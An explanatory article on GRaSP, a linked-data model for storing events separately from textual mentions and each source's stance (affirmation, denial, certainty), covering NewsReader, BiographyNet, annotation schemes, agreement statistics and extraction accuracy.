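# GRaSP: Piek Vossen and colleagues' model for separating events from what sources say about them

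## What problem was GRaSP built to solve?

GRaSP (Grounded Representation and Source Perspective) is a data model for storing events together with what different people and organisations have said about them. It keeps a single record of each event and links that record to every passage that mentions the event, the source of each passage, and the source's attitude, such as whether the source affirmed, denied or doubted the event. The model comes from the group around Piek Vossen and Antske Fokkens, computational linguists at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Fokkens and Vossen formally defined it in *GRaSP* (2017) with Marco Rospocher of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, Rinke Hoekstra of the publisher Elsevier and Willem van Hage of the Netherlands eScience Center.

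Two research projects of the 2010s created the need for GRaSP. NewsReader extracted events from news articles, and BiographyNet did much the same for biographical dictionaries. In both projects, many texts described the same event, but not always in the same way. The group wanted a database that merges the duplicates and still shows who disagrees with whom. These aims conflict because merging usually discards the differences.

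### Triples, events and mentions

GRaSP stores everything in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for data that programs exchange. An RDF statement is called a triple because it has three parts: a subject, a predicate and an object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) gives the example "Bob is a friend of Alice". Two of its other examples state that Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa and that Leonardo da Vinci created it. Because both triples include the Mona Lisa, a program can follow them from Bob to Leonardo. A set of triples therefore forms a graph, a network of things and the relations between them.

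A triple store is a database for triples, often billions of them. These three would form a small graph of Bob's friends and tastes. Users query a triple store in a language called SPARQL, by writing a pattern with a gap for the database to fill. For example, the query "Find everyone who is interested in something that Leonardo created" would return Bob.

In RDF, people, places and paintings have identifiers that look like web addresses, and anyone may reuse them. DBpedia, a database that draws its facts from Wikipedia, has an identifier for Leonardo. Two datasets that use it refer to the same man, even if they spell his name differently.

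A plain RDF triple has no place to record who asserted it. Named graphs partly solve this by giving a set of triples its own identifier, so that other triples can record who published the set. But W3C points out that the standard doesn't specify that a graph's name stands for its source, so users have to agree on that among themselves.

RDF also has no built-in way to represent events, so the group used the Simple Event Model (SEM), a small RDF vocabulary that Van Hage, Malaisé and colleagues presented in *Design and use of the Simple Event Model (SEM)* (2011). SEM links an event to its actors, place and time and imposes very few other constraints, so both historians and maritime-security analysts can use it. A typical SEM triple gives 26 December 2004 as the time of the Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami.

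GRaSP also builds on the distinction between an instance and a mention, which Fokkens, van Erp and colleagues (2013) applied to events in *GAF*. An instance is the single record of an event, person or thing in a real or assumed world. A mention is a piece of text, speech, image or sensor signal that refers to it. GAF, the Grounded Annotation Framework, links each instance to all its mentions, so annotators don't have to pick the one that expresses an event most clearly. Earlier schemes required that choice, and annotators typically agreed on it only about 55 per cent of the time.

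The 2013 paper discusses news articles from January 2009 that look back at the tsunami. One refers to "a 9.1 temblor in 2004", another to "the catastrophe four years ago". These are two mentions of one instance. A program that counts back four years from January 2009 gets 2005, which is wrong, but one that has linked the phrase to the instance can take the exact day from DBpedia.

Sources sometimes conflict. When two earthquakes struck near Manokwari in Indonesia on 4 January 2009, Xinhuanet gave a magnitude of 7.7, Bloomberg gave 7.6 and 7.4, and the Jakarta Post gave 7.3. Fokkens and colleagues thought the two higher figures probably belonged to one quake and the two lower figures to the other. Their framework can put each outlet's figures in a separate named graph, so nobody has to decide immediately which are right, and researchers can preserve the disagreement if they want to study it.

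### News in four languages, lives in several dictionaries

NewsReader, an EU-funded project, worked on news in English, Dutch, Spanish and Italian. Its software was meant to extract what happened, when and where it happened, and who took part. Vossen, Rigau and colleagues (2014) wrote in *NewsReader* that it was also meant to compare thousands of sources, to fill gaps in one from another and to find where they disagree. LexisNexis, a company that archives news, estimated that it took in more than a million articles every working day. A search engine over such an archive returns a list of articles that somebody still has to read.

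The largest collection the project processed came from LexisNexis and covered the car industry from 2003 to 2015. Vossen, Agerri and colleagues (2016) report in *NewsReader* that it contained about 2.3 million articles and 842 million mentions. The software reduced these mentions to about 42 million events and 2.3 million people, companies, places and other entities, an average of roughly nineteen mentions per event or entity. The collection yielded 1.1 billion triples.

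All of those articles were in English, however. The project tested merging across languages on only 30 English articles about Airbus and their Dutch and Spanish translations. It therefore showed separately that the method runs at scale and that it can be applied across languages, but it did not do both at once.

BiographyNet (2012–2016) had fewer texts, but they covered a much longer period. It built on the Biography Portal of the Netherlands, which holds about 125,000 biographies of some 76,000 people, from 23 sources that go back to the eighteenth century. The same person can therefore appear in several dictionaries, written generations apart by editors with different ideas of who mattered. Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues (2018), in *BiographyNet*, found that women make up 2.1 per cent of the entries in one of the large general dictionaries, which includes many Protestant clergymen,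 and 7 per cent in its successor. A historian who finds a fact in the database needs to know which source it came from.

The project designed a screen for that purpose. A historian clicks on a date of birth and sees which biographies agree with it, contradict it or partly confirm it, with the relevant words highlighted in the original text. Facts that the software extracts go into a new biographical entry beside the old ones, so conflicting facts never overwrite what an editor wrote.

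### One sale, two headlines

On 17 June 2013 Britain's *Telegraph* ran the headline "Porsche family buys back 10 pc stake from Qatar". The broadcaster Al Arabiya's English site ran "Qatar Holding sells 10% stake in Porsche to founding families". Vossen and colleagues use the two headlines to show what NewsReader should do with its input.

First the software has to find the participants in each headline and give them identifiers. If "Qatar" and "Qatar Holding" get the same identifier, they count as the same party. The software then has to recognise that "buys" and "sells" can describe the same transaction, and work out who is the buyer and who is the seller, since the two headlines have different grammatical subjects. Finally, it compares dates, because NewsReader ties every event to a time. If Qatar sold 10 per cent on another day, that would be a separate event.

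If everything matches, the two mentions become one event, a purchase on 17 June 2013 in which the Porsche family bought a 10 per cent stake from Qatar. If there were two separate records, anyone adding up the sales would conclude that Qatar had sold 20 per cent in a day. A single record can also include details reported later. Neither party disclosed the price at the time, but if a later article reports it, the price is added to the same record with a pointer to that article.

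Vossen and colleagues call matching this pair of headlines "a real challenge". The verbs "buy" and "sell" share no entry in WordNet, the dictionary of synonym groups that the software relies on. The software also failed to identify the "founding families", and it linked one of the Qatari parties to the state and the other to the Qatar Investment Authority. Only very loose rules match the two headlines, and such rules also group unrelated events together.

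Suppose the merge succeeds, but a third source then denies the sale. A database that kept only the merged fact could ignore the denial and go on listing the sale. It could delete the sale, and with it two reports that may well be correct. Or it could store both "the sale took place" and "the sale did not take place" without recording who made each claim. In each case the user loses the most important information, which is that a third outlet disagrees with the other two, and which outlets they are. GRaSP keeps the one event, adds a third mention, and records that this source denied what the other two affirmed.

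Even when no source denies an event, the bare fact omits what sources think of it. "Qatar sold 10 per cent of Porsche" leaves out two views quoted in the Al Arabiya article: Qatar Holding presents the transaction as a logical step, and a commentator named Bamler considers it positive because the stake returns to the families.

### Content plus stance

Fokkens and colleagues (2017) define a perspective as the content of one or more statements together with the source's stance on that content. The content is the information the source chose to include. The stance covers how certain the source is, whether it affirms or denies the content, and what judgment, sentiment or emotion it expresses. This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "perspective", which is more or less an opinion.

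A source's perspective includes its stance and, less obviously, its choice of facts. A newspaper can steer its readers by choosing which facts to report, even when every sentence is true, neutrally worded and stated with complete confidence. Fokkens and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions someone's ethnicity, or the political preference of an expert it quotes on a social question. Another article may omit that detail and take the same stance, and a model that recorded only stance would treat the two as the same. GRaSP therefore has to count omissions as part of perspective and represent plain factual reports as well as opinions.

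A source's omissions can be found only by comparing it with other sources. The event record pools what all the sources have reported, so when one source appears not to mention part of it, either the source left that part out or the software missed the passage. BiographyNet had a similar problem when it counted which people the dictionaries mention most. Because their name-recognition software could miss some people altogether, Fokkens and colleagues instead counted every string that looked remotely like a name. A historian could quickly discard the strings that weren't names, but nobody could spot a name missing from the list. Anyone who wants to interpret what a newspaper leaves out needs the same kind of completeness.

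### Six requirements

The model took about five years to reach a working application. GAF (2013) linked instances to mentions but had no layer for a source's stance. In 2016, Chantal van Son and colleagues published a scheme for annotating perspectives in text. The long NewsReader article from the same year already uses the name GRaSP and cites a 2015 paper for the details. The full definition followed in September 2017 at a workshop in Varna, Bulgaria. In 2018, the group used the model in Leolani, a robot that records who told it what.

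The 2017 paper sets out six requirements drawn from NewsReader, BiographyNet and some newer projects on subtler signs of perspective, such as calling someone a thief rather than a suspect. Each requirement appears here with a question a user might ask.

1. The model should hold different perspectives on the same person, claim or topic side by side. "Which newspapers affirm that Qatar sold its stake, and which deny it?"
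2. It should record the source of every perspective, so that users can collect all the views of one source or group sources by the views they share. "What else has this newspaper written about Porsche, and has it changed its mind?"
3. It should let users compare content by meaning, and see whether two sources report the same thing, something more specific, or the same thing in a different frame. "Who wrote 'murdered', which implies intent, and who wrote 'killed', which could be an accident?"
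4. It should cover a wide range of phenomena: sentiment, emotion, judgment, negation, certainty, speculation, reporting, framing and salience. "Who was speculating about a sale beforehand, and did they turn out to be right?"
5. It should keep alternative readings of one statement, which may be ambiguous on purpose, badly phrased or just difficult for software. "Did the minister deny the meeting, or only deny knowing about it?"
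6. It should show the full provenance of its contents, including how the analysis came about. "Did a historian decide that this passage is a denial, or did a program?"

The fifth is the least developed. Fokkens and colleagues had no room in a short paper to show how the model represents alternative readings.

The sixth matters to historians, as a case from BiographyNet shows. Most people in the Biography Portal lived in the Netherlands, so a program that resolves every ambiguous place name to the candidate nearest the Netherlands will nearly always be right. Its few errors hardly matter in a study of where officials in The Hague were born, but they would ruin a study of officials in the colonies, because settlers named many colonial towns after Dutch ones and the program would place all of those towns in Europe.

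## How does GRaSP keep an event apart from what is said about it?

GRaSP divides its data into three layers. The instance layer contains events, people and things, and the relations between them. The mention layer contains the passages that refer to them, and the attribution layer contains each source's stance.

The first two layers come from GAF, and Fokkens and colleagues describe the third as GRaSP's main addition.

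### Instances and mentions

An event can have a record in the instance layer even if it never happened. In April 2004 the carmaker DaimlerChrysler refused to put $7–8 billion into Mitsubishi Motors, and four news outlets reported the refusal. Slides from the NewsReader project show the investment as an event, with its participants and the amount, plus the word "NOT". Without that record, there would be nothing to link the four reports to.

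A mention's identifier combines the address of a document with a position in it. Vossen, Laparra and colleagues (2015), in *Interoperability of cross-lingual and cross-document event detection*, give the example of a Wikinews article about an Airbus A380 on a test flight from Frankfurt to Chicago in March 2007. The article mentions the flight three times, as "flight" in the headline and the first sentence, and as "flying" in the second sentence. The identifier of the first mention ends in "char=19,25", the word's position in the text. All three mentions link to one record of the flight, and a reader who doubts something in that record can go back to the original wording.

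Tonelli, Serafini and Sprugnoli (2013), in *Denoting Data in the Grounded Annotation Framework*, argue that separating the mention layer from the instance layer means neither has to compromise on what it can represent. One of the reports on the 2009 earthquakes near Manokwari, which Fokkens and colleagues used to illustrate GAF, placed a quake "75 kilometers (50 miles)" west of the city. Fifty miles is about 80 kilometres, so at least one figure is only approximate. The mention layer keeps the reporter's words, and the instance layer can take the exact location from a seismological database. An instance can also have no mention, for example when a text only implies that somebody took part.

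### Stances and sources

In the attribution layer, each mention gets an attribution node, a small record that holds the stance and points to the source. Six relations join everything together:

| Relation | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| grasp:denotedBy | an instance or a claim | the exact words that express it |
| grasp:denotedIn | an instance or a claim | a sentence, paragraph or document that contains it somewhere |
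| grasp:hasAttribution | a mention | its attribution node |
| rdf:value | an attribution node | the stance, such as a certain denial |
| prov:wasAttributedTo | an attribution node | the source that published the statement |
| grasp:wasAttributedTo | an attribution node | a source quoted in the text |

The last two relations look almost identical but have different purposes. The first comes from PROV, a W3C vocabulary for recording where data came from. The group added the second because newspapers print many statements that they don't endorse. If a paper quotes a minister who denies a meeting, the paper has only published the minister's denial. With a single relation for both, a search for people who deny the meeting would return the minister and the paper without distinguishing them.

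A year earlier, Van Son and colleagues had instead placed the stance inside the mention layer. In their annotation scheme, hasAttribution links the words for the source to the words for the thing the source has an attitude to. They give two example sentences: "John appreciates that Mary organized his birthday party" and "Bill said Mary did not organize the event at all". Both link to one record of Mary organising the party. John's stance is recorded under the identifier A1 and Bill's under A2.

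That arrangement suits annotators, who work by marking words in a text. The 2017 version puts the stance in its own layer and links it to the person or organisation that is its source. This makes it easier to include a publisher not named in the sentence, or to collect one person's views from hundreds of articles that refer to that person in different ways. Fokkens and colleagues add that separate layers leave more room for different interpretations of the same mention.

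### Giving a claim its own identifier

The denotedIn relation must start from an identifier, so GRaSP puts a claim such as "vaccination causes death" in its own named graph, which supplies one.

GAF's named graphs were larger. Each covered one newspaper article and was linked to the outlet by a relation called accordingTo. Other graphs held the linguistic analysis, so a user could see that the software had derived "the tsunami swept across the Indian Ocean" from the grammar of a particular sentence.

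NewsReader made the graphs much smaller, with one for each relation between an event and a participant, place or time. In the project's slides, one graph contains only the statement that the company Magyar Suzuki took part in a sale, and another contains only the statement that a sale took place in South Africa. Further triples can then attach a source, such as the publication Peru Autos Report, to a single relation. If two newspapers name the same buyer, the database stores that relation once with two sources, whereas with a graph for each article it would have to store the relation twice.

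The slides attach the factuality value to the event itself, inside another small graph. By 2016, Vossen and colleagues had moved it to an attribution object. For the Porsche sale, one such object holds the value "certain, positive, non-future" and links to both newspapers.

### Three sentences about measles

Fokkens and colleagues show how the whole model works with three statements about measles and vaccines:

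1. Measles vaccination prevented an estimated 17.1 million deaths between 2000 and 2014.
2. A search result contained 108 deaths that resulted from four different measles vaccines.
3. There have been no reported measles deaths in the United States since 2003.

Vossen and colleagues start with the instance layer, which has records for measles, vaccination and death. Two causal relations, "vaccination causes death" and "measles causes death", connect these records. Both are claims, and storing them in the database doesn't mean that either is true.

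Next they use denotedIn to link the vaccination claim to sentences 1 and 2 and the measles claim to sentence 3. At this point a researcher could find every passage about the dangers of vaccines, but couldn't tell who takes which side.

The attribution layer adds that information. Each sentence gets an attribution node with the value CT_POS for a certain affirmation or CT_NEG for a certain denial. The sources in the diagram include the World Health Organization (WHO), the news editor Brian Shilhavy and Anne Schuchat, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The paper's prose doesn't match these sources to the sentences, so the last column below matches them based on what each sentence says.

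| Sentence | Claim | Value | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vaccination causes death | CT_NEG | WHO |
| 2 | vaccination causes death | CT_POS | "the search result", published by Shilhavy |
| 3 | measles causes death | CT_NEG | Schuchat |

A user who wants every source that denies the vaccination claim can now follow the links from the claim to the sources. In SPARQL, leaving out the lines that define the abbreviations, the query could look like this:

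```
SELECT ?source ?link WHERE {
  GRAPH ?claim { ex:vaccination sem:causes ex:death }
  ?claim   grasp:denotedIn       ?passage .
  ?passage grasp:hasAttribution  ?node .
  ?node    rdf:value             fact:CT_NEG ;
           ?link                 ?source .
  FILTER (?link IN (prov:wasAttributedTo, grasp:wasAttributedTo))
}
```

The GRAPH line finds the claim, and the next two lines find the passages that contain it and their attribution nodes. The query keeps only the denials and returns their sources. The variable "?link" shows whether each source published the denial or is quoted. Replacing CT_NEG with CT_POS returns the sources that affirm the claim.

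### What the example gets wrong

The query would return the WHO, but sentence 1 is about the deaths that vaccines prevent and doesn't deny that a vaccine has ever killed anyone. Fokkens and colleagues admit that they simplified here, and explain that GRaSP could store "vaccination prevents death" as a separate claim and record that it opposes the other one. A source could then hold both views without contradicting itself, because a vaccine can save millions of people and occasionally kill someone. The paper leaves the details of linking opposing claims for later.

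Sentence 3 seems to fit even less well. It covers one country over a limited period, while the claim "measles causes death" has no place or date. As a result, a search for people who deny that measles kills would return Schuchat. The paper does point out that opponents of vaccination can use the sentence to argue that measles isn't deadly, and supporters can use it to argue that the vaccine works. The stored value fits only the opponents' reading.

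SEM has relations for place and time, so a more careful annotator could store the narrower claim that measles caused deaths in the United States after 2003. But then sentence 3 would no longer share a claim with sources that discuss measles deaths in general, and someone would have to connect the two claims. A narrower claim is less likely to distort a source, but fewer sources will share it.

Framing raises the same difficulty. If "killed" and "murdered" are linked to one event, only the wording of the mentions records the difference between them. If they are linked to two events, sources that choose different words no longer appear to disagree. Fokkens and colleagues leave framing for later work, along with scope, meaning which part of a statement a source denies or doubts. A second attribution node could hold a second reading of an ambiguous sentence, but the paper doesn't show how a user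 would know that the two readings are alternatives.

Querying the instance layer alone is also risky, because it stores "Vaccination causes death" alongside claims that nobody disputes. A program that searches only for causes of death will return vaccination as an answer. Users who want facts have to check the attribution layer every time and decide whom to believe.

### When are two reports about the same event?

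GRaSP can compare what sources think of an event only after their reports have been matched to the same event. As with the Porsche headlines, NewsReader's software does this by comparing actions, dates and participants. Users can set how strict each comparison is, and the rules vary with the kind of event. Two reports of a person saying something match only if the speaker is the same. Location matters for a journey but not for a financial transaction.

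The 2015 paper shows how easily this can go wrong. Its second text about the A380, from Airbus, describes a tour from 19 to 28 March 2007 with stops in New York, Chicago, Washington, Hong Kong, Frankfurt and Munich. Vossen and colleagues merge this tour with the flight reported by Wikinews. They keep a Qantas flight of October 2008 separate because its date is different, even though the report on it also uses the phrase "maiden flight".

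The Qantas decision is clearly right, but the merge looks doubtful because it produces a single flight dated 19 March with Hong Kong and Munich among its places, which implies that the aircraft made the whole tour in a day. A better record would have one event for the tour and a separate event for each flight, linked to the tour by SEM's subEventOf relation.

Within a single article, the software treats verbs that are close enough in meaning as one event. In one of the 2016 examples, it groups "shot" with "injured". A police officer who admits shooting at a man but denies injuring him would then seem to affirm and deny the same thing. *Storyteller* (van Meersbergen, van der Zwaan and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a tool for visualising NewsReader's data, includes a record that lists "stop", "difficulty" and "pressure" as different wordings of one event. Errors like these can create false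 disagreements, and a missed match can hide a real one. Readers have to check the links to the original passages to discover the mistake.

Van Meersbergen and colleagues found less to merge in BiographyNet, where few events appeared in several documents because biographies mostly describe what happened to their own subjects. Their display for historians therefore groups events by type and year, showing, for example, who was born or studied in the same year. Historians can use it to compare people's lives, but it makes little use of GRaSP's ability to set several accounts of one event side by side.

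### Why not use an existing model?

Several other vocabularies cover part of the same ground:

| Model | What it records | What GRaSP needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| Marl | opinions in a text and what they are about | the holder of each opinion, factual statements, images and sound |
| Web Annotation | a note or label attached to a document | a link that works in both directions |
| NIF (NLP Interchange Format) | pieces of text, their positions and any annotations on them | sources and their stances |
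| PROV | where data came from and what process produced it | the content of a claim and the stance on it |

Marl is the closest to GRaSP in purpose. Its central node is the opinion, which links to the thing under discussion and to the text. Fokkens and colleagues object that this mixes layers they keep separate. Marl records the document in which an opinion appeared but not who held it, so it doesn't seem to let users collect all of one person's views. It also covers only openly subjective opinions, while a source in GRaSP can take a stance by stating a plain fact.

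The objection to Web Annotation, a W3C standard, is more philosophical. An annotation in that model has a body and a target, and the body is always about the target. If the record of an event were the body and a passage the target, the record would explain the passage. Fokkens and colleagues want to leave open whether the record determines how to read the passages or all the passages together determine what the record means.

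For historians who study how concepts change, it matters whether a record determines the meaning of the texts linked to it or takes its meaning from them. Suppose a record for measles links to medical texts from three centuries. If the record determines the meaning, an eighteenth-century doctor who wrote "measles" must have meant the modern disease. If the texts do, a historian can ask whether that doctor meant a different illness. GRaSP's denotedBy relation links the passage to the record without specifying which one determines the meaning.

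Vossen and colleagues also have a practical objection to Web Annotation, which they say requires the target's address to lead to the actual document. A research group can't guarantee that for someone else's news archive, and the archive's licence may forbid republishing the articles.

GRaSP incorporates NIF and PROV more than it competes with them. It writes its mention identifiers in NIF's format and uses PROV to record both publishers and the software that analysed a text.

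### Leaving the viewpoints in the documents

Storing every stance takes many triples. When a sentence quotes someone on a single claim, GRaSP needs five triples in addition to the claim itself: one to link the claim to the sentence, one to reach the attribution node, one for the value and two for the sources. In *It's the Same Old Story! Enriching Event-Centric Knowledge Graphs by Narrative Aspects*, Plötzky and Balke (2022) consider this kind of overhead too high. Their calculation concerns SEM, which can already give a participant different roles according to different authorities. In SEM's original example, the Netherlands is either an occupier or a liberator in Indonesia, depending on the authority. Each extra viewpoint on a role in SEM adds four triples and complicates queries.

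Plötzky and Balke therefore keep only undisputed facts in the graph and link each event to a collection of documents sorted by viewpoint. When a user asks whether, from an American point of view, Russia was the aggressor in a conflict, the system searches the American documents for support. They tested this with 1,883 articles on five conflicts, from two American, two British and two Russian outlets. A question-answering program looked for participants whom the articles presented as aggressors, threats, enemies or war criminals.

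Three people checked 180 of the results and judged most of them wrong or out of context, although agreement among them was only fair. The program sometimes treated a quotation as the outlet's own opinion, and sometimes cited an article in support of a claim that the article rejected. GRaSP can record both distinctions, but software still has to recognise them in the text. The program used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, so its error rate is a poor guide to how well the approach would work with current models.

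The system is also slow because it has to read documents again for each question. Plötzky and Balke cut the query time to about a third by storing some of the viewpoint information in advance, in an index that lists which participants had ever received each label in each viewpoint.

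## How are attribution, factuality and sentiment read from a text, and how reliably?

Before GRaSP can store a stance, a person or a program has to find it in the text. In 2016, Van Son and colleagues wrote the group's instructions for human annotators, which combine attribution, factuality and sentiment in one scheme. Earlier projects had marked each separately, in its own collection of texts and by its own rules. The 2016 scheme stays close to those older guidelines, partly so that the group could train software on the existing collections.

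### Source, cue and target

Every perspective in the scheme has a source who holds the attitude, a target that the attitude is about, and a cue, which is the wording that reveals the attitude. In "John likes Mary", John is the source, Mary is the target and "likes" is the cue.

The source is the author unless the text introduces somebody else. It can also be vague, as in "it is believed that". A single cue, such as "hope", can express both positive sentiment and uncertainty.

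Identifying the target of an attitude takes more care. "John is enjoying his birthday party organized by Mary" and "John appreciates that Mary organized his birthday party" contain the same facts, but in the first John likes the party, and in the second he likes the fact that Mary organised it. The type of target also limits the type of attitude. John can like or dislike Mary, but he can't affirm or deny her, so factuality applies only to events and to relations such as "Mary organised the party".

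### Four layers over one sentence

Annotators go through a text once for each layer. Van Son and colleagues had found that people get confused when they have to analyse everything at once, and expected small tasks to produce better agreement.

They demonstrate all four layers on one sentence from a news report. In it, investors and Western diplomats say they "might interpret Mbeki's support for Mugabe or the elections as a sign" that Africa doesn't intend to revive its economies through good government and more international trade. At the time, Thabo Mbeki was president of South Africa and Robert Mugabe was president of Zimbabwe.

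The annotator marks "said", "interpret", "support", "elections", "revitalizing", "government" and "trade" as events. A word counts only if it describes an event of its own, so in "demonstrations have taken place" the annotator would mark "demonstrations" and skip "taken place".

**Attribution.** The cue "said" links the investors and diplomats to everything that follows it. Within that target, "interpret" and "intent" introduce further attributions. "Support" shows what Mbeki thinks, but it doesn't introduce an attribution because he supports a man and some elections, not statements. The annotator leaves "support" for the opinion layer.

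**Factuality.** Each event now gets a value for three attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Certainty | certain, probable, possible, underspecified |
| Polarity | affirmative, negative, underspecified |
| Time | future, non-future, underspecified |

"Interpret" is possible, affirmative and future. The word "might" makes it only possible, nothing negates it, and the diplomats haven't done it yet.

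Certainty and polarity come from FactBank, a collection of news texts in which Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky marked how strongly each source commits to each event. The group added time because even a confident prediction can turn out wrong, so a future event is never quite as certain as a past one. They also added it because tense often doesn't show whether an event is past or future, since an event expressed by a noun, such as "elections", has no tense.

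In FactBank's terms, the diplomats are a nested source. Readers know their view only through the author, who reports it without necessarily sharing it. FactBank also gives the event a value for the author, usually "uncommitted". Van Son and colleagues record the author's position only if the author clearly agrees or disagrees. This saves work, but a missing value could mean either that the author stayed neutral or that the annotator overlooked something.

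**Opinion.** "Support" expresses Mbeki's positive attitude to Mugabe and to the elections. Other cues are less direct. "Good" evaluates the government through word choice, while "expanded international" states a fact about trade that counts in its favour here. The strongest opinions in the sentence are the diplomats' low regard for Mugabe and for Africa's economic policy. No single word expresses either, so a reader has to infer them from the whole clause. The group was still looking for a systematic way to annotate such cases.

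### Which part is in doubt?

"Harry was not killed with a knife" normally means that somebody killed Harry in another way. An annotator who marks "killed" as negative therefore wrongly records that Harry was not killed. Van Son and colleagues use the term "perspective scope" for the part of a statement that a cue affects, and they regard it as one of the main innovations of their scheme.

Their best example comes from FactBank. A report on a World Court ruling mentions two Libyans "suspected of blowing up a Pan Am jumbo jet over Scotland". FactBank labels the blowing up as probable, both for the author and for the unnamed people who suspect the two men. Yet the only doubt in the report is about who blew up the aircraft, not whether it blew up.

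The 2016 scheme therefore gives each relation its own value. It marks it as certain that the bombing destroyed a Pan Am jet, that it happened over Scotland and that it happened in 1988, but only possible that the two Libyans carried it out. With FactBank's single label, a search for sources that doubt the bombing would return this report.

The diplomats' sentence has a similar structure. They mainly question whether Africa will revive its economies through good government and trade, not whether it wants to revive them.

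GRaSP can represent such distinctions because a small named graph can hold a single relation. In 2016, however, the group still had to work out the details of the annotation rules.

### How far do human annotators agree?

If trained people can't agree on what a text expresses, there is no clear standard for software to meet. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

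kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each label 80 of 100 attributions as assertions and the other 20 as beliefs, they would agree on about 68 by chance. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

The group based its attribution layer on the Penn Attribution Relations Corpus (PARC), a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Agreement between PARC's annotators had a kappa of 0.87 for identifying attributions, but only 0.64 for labelling their type, such as assertion or belief. It was 0.61 for "scopal change", as in "I don't think he left", where the negation applies to "left". PARC's later release dropped both features because agreement on them was too low.

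The 2016 paper has no figures for agreement between annotators using its own scheme. The nearest substitute comes from *Annotating Perspectives on Vaccination* (Morante, van Son and colleagues, 2020), in which the same group annotated 294 web documents about vaccination for events, attribution, claims and opinions. They measured agreement with F1, which treats one annotator's marks as correct and combines the percentage of the second annotator's marks that match them with the percentage of the first annotator's marks that the second found. F1 doesn't correct for chance, so these figures aren't directly comparable with PARC's.

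| What the annotators marked | Documents compared | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Events related to vaccination | 5 | 88.2 |
| Sources of attributions | 25 | 91.7 |
| Cues of attributions | 25 | 90.6 |
| Attributed content | 25 | 90.6 |
| Claims | 50 | 42.4 |
| Sources of claims | 50 | 38.9 |
| Opinions on people and institutions | 82 | 50.5 |

People evidently find it easy to see who said what. Most disagreements about attribution arose because one annotator had simply missed a case.

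A "claim" here is a refutable statement that expresses a stance in the debate, which is a narrower meaning than in GRaSP. The annotators disagreed over whether to count statements that both camps accept, and over how firmly a source has to commit to a statement. The second annotator also had less training, so more training might have raised the score.

Opinions were difficult to annotate because they depended on context. One annotator marked a mention of parents who plan on "giving them the MMR shot" as criticism of the parents because the document as a whole opposes vaccination, but the other did not. Agreement rose to 61 in texts full of opinions. Morante and colleagues had already simplified the task by considering only opinions about people and institutions and leaving out who held them.

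The corpus has no factuality layer, so it can't show how well people agree on the affirmations and denials central to GRaSP. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025), from a project on the Israeli parliament, gives some indication. Three annotators labelled the same 100 Hebrew sentences, and all three identified the same claims in only 65 of them. Even in those 65, they seldom all chose identical labels for the group of features that includes certainty and polarity. The test was strict, because one differing label in the group counted as disagreement.

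### How the software finds a source

NewsReader's software contains modules that detect events, factuality and opinions, and a further program converts their output into GRaSP. According to Fokkens and colleagues, this program looks for verbs that introduce a source, such as "say" and "believe", and attributes what follows to the person speaking or believing. It attributes everything else to the author of the text.

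Treating the author as the default source is sensible for news. In *FACTAPPEAL*, Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025) annotated 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles and found nearly twice as many factual statements without a cited source as with one.

However, with this default, the software makes a false attribution when it misses a verb such as "said". *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) warns that if a program drops phrases such as "management attributed", a journalist can appear to endorse a company's explanation. In the Porsche story, Qatar Holding said its sale was a logical step. If the software misses "said", it attributes that opinion to Al Arabiya. If ten outlets carry the same company statement and the software misses the verb each time, the database will contain ten apparently independent supporters of the company's view.

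An example published by van Meersbergen and colleagues seems to contain this error. A *Financial Times* passage reports that certain people said they were "extremely concerned about the UK's difficulties in stopping the EU" from bringing in harmful measures. The record for "stopping" lists the newspaper's reporters as the only source, so a user who looked up the reporters' views would find the worry of the people they quoted.

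Verbs also don't mark every attribution. In the vaccination corpus, one of the most frequent cues was "according to", and 6 per cent of attributions had no cue. The source was implicit in 18 per cent.

### What the NewsReader team measured

Vossen and colleagues tested the software on a set of Wikinews articles called MEANTIME. They picked 100 events at random, with 1,043 triples in total, and two people compared each triple with the original text. A triple counted as correct only if every element was correct, and 55.1 per cent of them were.

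Merging mentions into single events caused many of the errors. Seventeen of the 100 events had more than one mention, and both raters accepted that all the mentions referred to the same event in only four of these cases. Without the merged events, accuracy rose to 69.7 per cent. Only 69 of the 100 events were accepted by both raters as proper events.

The modules did much better on standard tests than on MEANTIME. The module that recognises names scored an F1 of 91.4 on the usual English test and 70.9 on MEANTIME. The one that identifies who did what in a sentence fell from 85.6 to 34.8. Vossen and colleagues say the scores dropped partly because MEANTIME follows different annotation rules. Still, such errors probably affect attribution too, since it depends on identifying the subject of "said".

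They also ran the software on professional translations of the same articles. Ideally, every language would yield the same triples. The Spanish output reproduced 3.1 per cent of the English triples, and the Italian and Dutch outputs less than 1 per cent. The English output also contained errors, so these figures measure consistency across languages rather than accuracy.

The evaluation doesn't cover the modules for factuality, opinion and attribution. The figure of 55.1 per cent therefore concerns events, their types and their participants, and doesn't measure how often the software correctly identified a source or a denial. A test of factuality should have been possible, because *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) lists MEANTIME among the collections that record how far an author believes each event is real.

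### Wikinews in Storyteller

Fokkens and colleagues call accurate automatic extraction "a challenge for the future", but they consider the existing output useful to researchers. To demonstrate this, they ran Wikinews articles through the NewsReader software and published the result with an interactive display. The demonstration covers immigration and the external borders of the European Union.

The screen has two lists of sources, one for people and organisations quoted in the articles and one for authors and publishers. The events appear in the middle, with the original text beside them and charts of sentiment and factuality below. When a user selects a source, the events, text and charts change to match. For example, a researcher can select a politician, see which events that person talks about and how certain they sound, and then read the original sentences.

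The display is a version of Storyteller, which has three linked views. In the first, each participant is a coloured line along a timeline, and lines meet where participants take part in the same event. The second arranges events into stories. Each story has a climax, which the software chooses by counting mentions and giving more weight to those near the start of an article. The third lists the passages and highlights the word for the event.

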